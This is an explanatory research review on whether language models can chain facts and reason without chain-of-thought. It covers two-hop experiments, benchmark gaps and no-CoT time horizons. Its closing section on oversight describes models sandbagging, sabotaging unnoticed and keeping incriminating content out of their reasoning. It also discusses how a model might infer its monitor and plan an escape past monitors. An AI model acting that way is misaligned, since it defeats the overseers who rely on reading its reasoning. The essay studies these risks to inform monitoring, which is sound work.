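Some models didn't learn to combine facts at all. When people in the data had only four relations, training at first favored memorizing two-hop answers one by one. These answers used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for the single facts, even though the models would have done better overall by learning the single facts and combining them.

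Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation of why one copy isn't enough. In their eight-layer transformer, the answer to a single-hop question had formed by layer 5. From there, a simple linear formula could predict the final vector almost perfectly, so the upper layers were only converting the answer into output. For a two-hop question, however, those layers have to do the second lookup. If Hay's birthplace appeared in training only as a separate fact, training never required the upper layers to retrieve it.

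They tested this by training only the upper layers for longer on the isolated facts, giving them the internal vectors for the entity and the relation instead of words. Although the training included no new two-hop questions, direct answers improved substantially when the second hop was an isolated fact. The missing second copy and the representation mismatch are hard to separate here, because the training taught the layers both where to find the fact and what kind of vector to expect.

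Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a similar result without changing the model's internals. In a two-hop question of the form "Russ, spouse, birthplace", the model works out Hay, Russ's spouse, at the second position. They therefore also presented each single fact with a meaningless token in front, as in "blank, Hay, birthplace", which puts Hay in the same position. With this change, a small GPT-2-style model learned to answer all two-hop questions made from isolated facts.

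The extra format wasn't enough by itself. The model failed when only the isolated facts appeared in that format, and also when the training contained no two-hop questions. Training apparently had to include facts already used in two-hop questions in the same format as the isolated facts, so that the model could treat them alike. Venuto and Venuto also tried the identity examples without two-hop questions, in a world with 20 types of relation, and accuracy was zero. In a larger and sparser world, their own method improved accuracy, but not to 100% in the same number of training steps.

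### Data and depth

Longer chains make both training and architecture more demanding. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on facts about 500 invented people with 20 relations, along with questions of two, three or four hops. The table shows the smallest amounts of training data they tried that led to at least 80% accuracy on new questions:

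| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half the data for four hops, the model reached only 6% accuracy. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data needed grow exponentially with the number of hops. Three points can't establish an exact rate, and 20,000 examples may be more than two hops require. But Yao and colleagues also found a likely reason for the growth. Each additional hop multiplies the possible combinations of relations by 20. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. The number of combinations therefore matters much more than the number of facts in a chain.

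The order of the training data also made a large difference. When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough instead of two million. Mixing all the questions from the start helped only a little.

Yao and colleagues also found that the trained model looked up one entity after another as it went through the layers. They prove that the number of layers L must grow at least in proportion to the number of hops k, in the worst case and if the person named in the question doesn't affect where the model directs its attention:

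$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here p is the number of bits used for each number in the model, d is the length of its vectors, and H is the number of attention heads in each layer. For the smallest GPT-2, d is 768 and H is 12. With 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The theorem shows that long enough chains need more layers, but its bound is too loose to be useful for chains of two, three or four hops. The layer-by-layer lookups are better evidence of a practical limit.

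### Reading the bridge entity

Reading a model's vectors can sometimes show how far it got before its direct answer went wrong, which the CoT control can't do. If Lennon is readable in the middle layers and the model still doesn't answer "Yoko Ono", the first hop probably worked and the failure came later.

Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity at the head entity in 41–78% of the failed questions, depending on the model. Failing to decode it is much weaker evidence that the model didn't identify it. In Llama 3 8B, they could decode it in 46% of the failures and also in 46% of the correct answers, so either the model often answers correctly without identifying the bridge entity, or Patchscopes often misses it.

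In their work on SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues also used Patchscopes and found the bridge entity more often for the types of question that models answered well without chain-of-thought. This fits the idea that some of the difficulty lies in the first hop, but familiar entities could also be both easier for models to use and easier for Patchscopes to detect.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a correct answer often comes with no sign of an intermediate step. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on questions where the model knew all the parts and got the combined answer right. The English opposite was usually readable in the intermediate layers when the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, but the director's name usually wasn't when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, the presence of an intermediate answer was only weakly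 related to accuracy (r² = 0.22).

A better predictor was whether a single fixed shift could map the input vectors to the answer vectors across the whole task (r² of 0.65). Where such a shift exists, the model seems to go straight from the film to the director's birth year. It could have learned this link from documents that mention both, and the film's age also gives a rough idea of the birth year. A high direct score with no readable bridge entity is therefore a reason to check for shortcuts.

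A model can also use both reasoning and memorization to reach a single answer. Balesni and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-hop circuits running alongside shortcut circuits. Sorting items into "reasoned" and "memorized" may therefore be too simple.

Other methods for reading vectors have missed differences between models. Johnston and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the bridge entity in their small models. The probes did no better on models that could answer new two-hop questions than on models that had only memorized answers, though this difference in ability shows that the two kinds of model worked differently. Experiments that change a vector and observe the answer are more reliable because they show whether the model uses the information in it.

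### Which limits training can remove

Of these explanations, only a shortage of layers implies a fixed limit, and only for a given architecture. But a shortage of layers can hardly explain why large models fail on two hops, because Yao and colleagues' GPT-2 learned to do four hops with 12 layers, while Llama 3 8B failed on Russ and Hay with 32.

Layer order is probably not a fixed limit, because a model that can't run its layers in a different order can still learn the same fact again in a later layer. But if every fact needs two copies, a model that is already full can hold only about half as many facts. Looped models avoid this duplication, and in Zhang and colleagues' natural-language tests they correctly answered 62–66% of questions that joined two isolated facts.

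Training can overcome the representation mismatch and the missing second copy, at least in small models. Zhang and colleagues did this by retraining the upper layers, and Venuto and Venuto did it by changing only the training examples. Ordinary pretraining may do the same for well-known facts, such as who created Python.

For longer chains, the amount of training data needed could be a serious practical limit even if the architecture imposes none. Few real documents answer four-hop questions without stating the steps, so companies would have to generate millions of examples to teach models to answer questions they can already answer by writing out their reasoning.

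Nobody has shown that these remedies work for facts like those about Russ and Hay in a large pretrained model, and both attempts by Balesni and colleagues failed. A good next test would be to fine-tune such a model on questions about people other than Russ that use Hay's birthplace as the second hop, and then ask where Russ's spouse was born. If the model still answered correctly only with CoT, a missing second copy would no longer be a good explanation.

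## Whether a two-hop gap predicts a gap on other tasks

Joining two facts is very basic reasoning, so Balesni and colleagues argue that if models fundamentally couldn't do it without writing out the steps, many complex tasks, including harmful ones, would probably need written reasoning too. This argument assumes that two-hop questions are easier for a model than complex work. They are easier for a person, but a model answering one directly has to recall a fact from its weights and use it to recall another before it produces a word, which much complex work doesn't require.

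### Chains, sums and tables

Greenblatt's sums of two facts, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land, don't require a model to chain facts, because it can look up both numbers at the same time. Without CoT, Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these sums right with filler, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right with the question repeated.

Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Gemini's score fell to 36.0% and Opus 4.5's to 7.3%. Opus 4.5 can recall the elements, since it got almost all of Greenblatt's single-hop questions right. If it could use an unwritten sum as reliably as a written one, it should have scored about 85%. The harder questions used slightly different facts, but the kind of fact had made little difference on the easier ones.

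Addition also has to wait for the two lookups, so the models can do two steps in sequence when the second is arithmetic. They have much more trouble when they have to use the total to look up another fact. This fits the layer-order explanation, because the models may not compute the total until after the layers that store facts about elements. It fits the representation-mismatch explanation equally well, because the vector for a computed total may not work like the vector for a written number.

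Recalling many facts at once seems to be less of a problem than chaining them. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add numbers from six facts, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the right total, which was typically almost 300. But Greenblatt had expected sums to be easier than chains by an even wider margin, so parallel recall is also somewhat difficult.

In one test, Greenblatt put a table for each hop in the prompt, such as a list of physics laureates by year, so that models did not have to recall the facts. With the problem and the tables repeated, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions without CoT. When models had to answer from memory, all of them were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers to follow three or four hops, and its trouble with trivia must come largely from having to recall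 the facts from its weights.

One likely reason is that attention can copy an entry from the prompt at many different layers, whereas a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it. A table also allows a shortcut because every row is in the prompt. While processing the row that links Tesla to 86, a model can already look up where 86 leads. If it does this for all rows at once and repeats the process, each round doubles the length of the jumps, from one hop to two, four, eight and sixteen, so four rounds are enough for ten hops. It isn't clear from the scores whether any model works this way, but GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ten-hop lookups doesn't prove that it can take ten steps in sequence.

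A two-hop gap should therefore predict a gap reasonably well on tasks where a model must recall unrelated facts one after another. It is a poor predictor for tasks where the relevant information is already in the model's context, as when a programming agent has just read the files it is working on.

### Gains on standard tests

Having the information in the prompt doesn't guarantee a small gap, though. Kurtulush compared direct answers with CoT on five widely used tests, using two Qwen models and one Llama model:

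| Test | Direct score | Average gain from CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 14–40% | 60.6 points |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5–32% | 60.5 points |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 69–82% | 3.2 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82–95% | 1.4 points |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 52–74% | 1.2 points |

A GSM8K problem contains nearly all the numbers the model needs, so there is little to recall, yet the gap is still about 60 points. The need for written steps in long calculations evidently has little to do with recall.

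To see whether the number of steps matters, Kurtulush sorted the problems by length. These are the GSM8K results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Calculation steps | Problems | Direct | CoT | CoT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 44 points |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 41 points |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 74 points |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% | 86 points |

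Direct accuracy drops sharply after three steps, while accuracy with CoT hardly changes. (The 7.1% in the last row is a single correct answer.) But the gap is already 44 points on one-step problems, and the number of steps can't explain that part. The model might have trouble turning the story into a calculation without writing, or the terse format might be lowering its score.

When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, the gap stayed between 60 and 65 points for all three models, so memorized answers don't explain the pattern. But Qwen-2.5-32B's direct score dropped by 9.5 points, so a few of its answers may have been memorized.

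The average for programming combines opposite results. CoT raised the score of Qwen-2.5-32B by 23.2 points and that of the Llama model by 9.1, but lowered that of Qwen-2.5-7B by 28.7, which Kurtulush can't explain. The direct condition also allowed 256 tokens to leave room for the program, and a model can work through a problem while it writes the code. The test therefore compares writing the program immediately with explaining it first. Kurtulush's breakdown of this test by depth isn't usable, because its direct scores for Qwen-2.5-32B are from before the scoring error was corrected.

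### Why a small gap can mislead

The gains of 1 to 3 points on ARC-Challenge and MMLU might suggest that models do the reasoning for these tests silently. More likely, most of the questions need very little reasoning. Kurtulush cites Sprague and colleagues, who found that 95% of the gain from CoT on MMLU came from questions where the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Suppose that 5% of a test's questions need a long calculation, that CoT adds 60 points on those, and that it adds nothing on the rest. The average gain is then

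$$0.05 \times 60 = 3 \text{ points}$$

which is about what Kurtulush measured on MMLU. A model could have this gap even if it could do almost no multi-step reasoning without writing.

ARC-Challenge also left little room for improvement, at most 5 to 18 points above the direct scores. In 2018, no system did significantly better than guessing on these questions. Models have improved greatly since then, but they have also probably seen many of the questions in training, and a memorized answer needs no reasoning steps in either condition.

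The CoT gap also shrinks when a model has learned hardly any of the facts, as happened on the four-step questions from Gu and colleagues. Such a model will score low both with and without CoT.

### Problems that outgrow the layers

A theoretical result helps separate the trivia problem from the calculation problem. A fixed number of layers limits how many steps a forward pass can perform in sequence. Starting from this limit, *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of such fixed depth can reach on it.

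For some tasks, the ceiling is no better than guessing once the input is long enough. One example from He and colleagues amounts to tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. Each token names one of 60 possible rearrangements, and the model has to give their combined effect, so guessing is right one time in 60. A model that writes down the running result after each token can solve the task at any length. He and colleagues prove that replacing this chain with filler, or any other text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, lowers accuracy to the ceiling, whatever the training method.

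The small transformers behaved as predicted. Those trained to write the chain solved the task at every length tested, from 8 to 128 tokens, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Models trained without a chain could handle only short inputs, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

A two-hop question always has two steps, so this theorem doesn't rule out a transformer with enough layers answering it directly. The failure on Russ and Hay must have another cause, such as where or how the model stored the facts. Better training could remove that cause completely, but the model would still need chain-of-thought to track a long enough series of rearrangements. The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, though, and doesn't give the length at which a particular model fails, so we can't use it to decide whether a given plan is too long for a 100-layer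 model to handle without chain-of-thought.

He and colleagues also erased the finished reasoning of open models on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME. This lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 82 points. The drop probably overstates how much the problems require written steps, because a finished chain usually contains the answer, so erasing it also removes the answer. The models had also learned to reason at length, and might do worse without a chain than models trained to answer directly.

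### The length of problem a model can solve directly

A time horizon summarizes direct-answer ability on many problems in one number. The experimenter needs an estimate of how long each problem would take a person, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, such as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

where t is the time a person needs and s controls how quickly success falls as problems get longer. The horizon h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

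Greenblatt estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems without CoT, with a doubling time of about nine months. The main weakness is that the human times were a language model's estimates, not measurements. If the estimates were all twice the true times, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes but the doubling time would be the same. If the model overestimated mainly the times for hard problems, the true growth would also be slower. Ward and colleagues found slower growth on a much broader set of tasks.

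GPT-6 Astra broke that trend. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, the model's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Ward and colleagues had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The estimate for Astra is unreliable because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, which leaves the curve almost flat. The short-answer tests alone give a horizon of 2.5 hours. To get a more plausible figure, the evaluators added ten imaginary tests, with problems that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes. Their median estimate is about an hour with one imaginary test and about 16 minutes with twenty, so the result depends heavily on how many they add.

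When a commenter asked why this assumption was reasonable, the evaluators replied that Astra does badly on certain short puzzles, so there are probably some long tests it would fail completely. The commenter agreed, but said that Astra might well solve half of all problems in the two-to-four-hour range and may not have a well-defined horizon at all. The commenter's argument is stronger, because the existence of tests that Astra would fail completely doesn't justify assuming any particular number of them.

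Even if 19 minutes is correct, Astra may not reliably solve shorter problems. The fitted curve falls slowly (s = 0.554). Its success rate drops below 80% for problems longer than about a minute and a half, but is still 34% for problems that take an hour.

Direct scores also improved very unevenly between GPT-5.5 and Astra:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
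| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Lookups in a table | 63% | 100% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra became perfect at following chains through a table but only slightly better at sudoku. It got the question that starts from Einstein's birth city right only 20% of the time, though Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer such questions in under two minutes. Trivia chains are apparently harder for models than we would expect from how long they take people, so a gap on them may exaggerate how much a model needs CoT on other tasks.

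Two models are too few to measure how well the CoT gap on two-hop questions predicts the gap on other tasks. A better test would measure both gaps in dozens of models. This could show whether models that answer two-hop questions without CoT better than their general ability would suggest also depend less on CoT for other tasks.

### What the gap means for oversight

Greenblatt thinks the models' trouble with trivia may reflect a more general weakness in what current models can do within a forward pass. The experiment with sums and elements partly supports this, because the models had trouble recalling something that depended on a result they had just worked out. For example, an agent might need to do this when it silently infers which monitoring system is watching it and then recalls that system's weaknesses.

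A reader asked Greenblatt whether a model planning sabotage would realistically ever need to combine facts it hadn't seen together in training. Greenblatt answered that a model's best opportunities for sabotage or escape will probably come when the information isn't in its prompt, but that the facts it needs will be much more closely associated than those in the test questions. Results from Balesni and colleagues also suggest that association matters, since their models could use two new facts directly when both had appeared in one document. I find this the stronger argument, because texts on computer security discuss monitoring systems together with their weaknesses, whereas hardly any text connects Tesla with radon.

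It is also unclear how much silent reasoning a model would need to do harm. Subramani guesses simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes up to about three hops, and escaping human control takes many more. Commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about what the new horizon means. One argued that even four minutes of silent thought is enough to consider escaping and look for harmless-seeming ways to investigate it, and that a model can repeat this any number of times during a long task. Another commenter thought an hour wasn't enough to plan an escape past good monitors.

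Repetition helps a model less than it would help a person. As He and colleagues explain, when a transformer computes a vector at one position, it can use vectors from earlier positions only if they come from lower layers. A model therefore can't keep extending unwritten reasoning from one token to the next unless it passes some of the results through the text. This is reassuring about long hidden plans, but their theorems don't guarantee that the text will be honest or readable.

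A CoT gap also shows only that a model has to write to solve a problem, not that it will write down its motives. It could write out a calculation in full and then deliberately report a wrong result without writing that it was doing so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which are the tasks on which a model has the least need to write.

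The control condition would also be useful in the whole-task tests of oversight that Balesni and colleagues recommend. If an agent can complete a sabotage task only when it is allowed to write out its reasoning, a monitor can read at least some of the reasoning the task requires. If the agent succeeds just as often without CoT, the company can't rely on reading its CoT to catch sabotage. The results would apply only to the model and task tested, however, and a failure without CoT wouldn't reveal its cause. Researchers would still need simpler experiments with chains, sums and tables to judge whether a new architecture is likely to remove the limitation.
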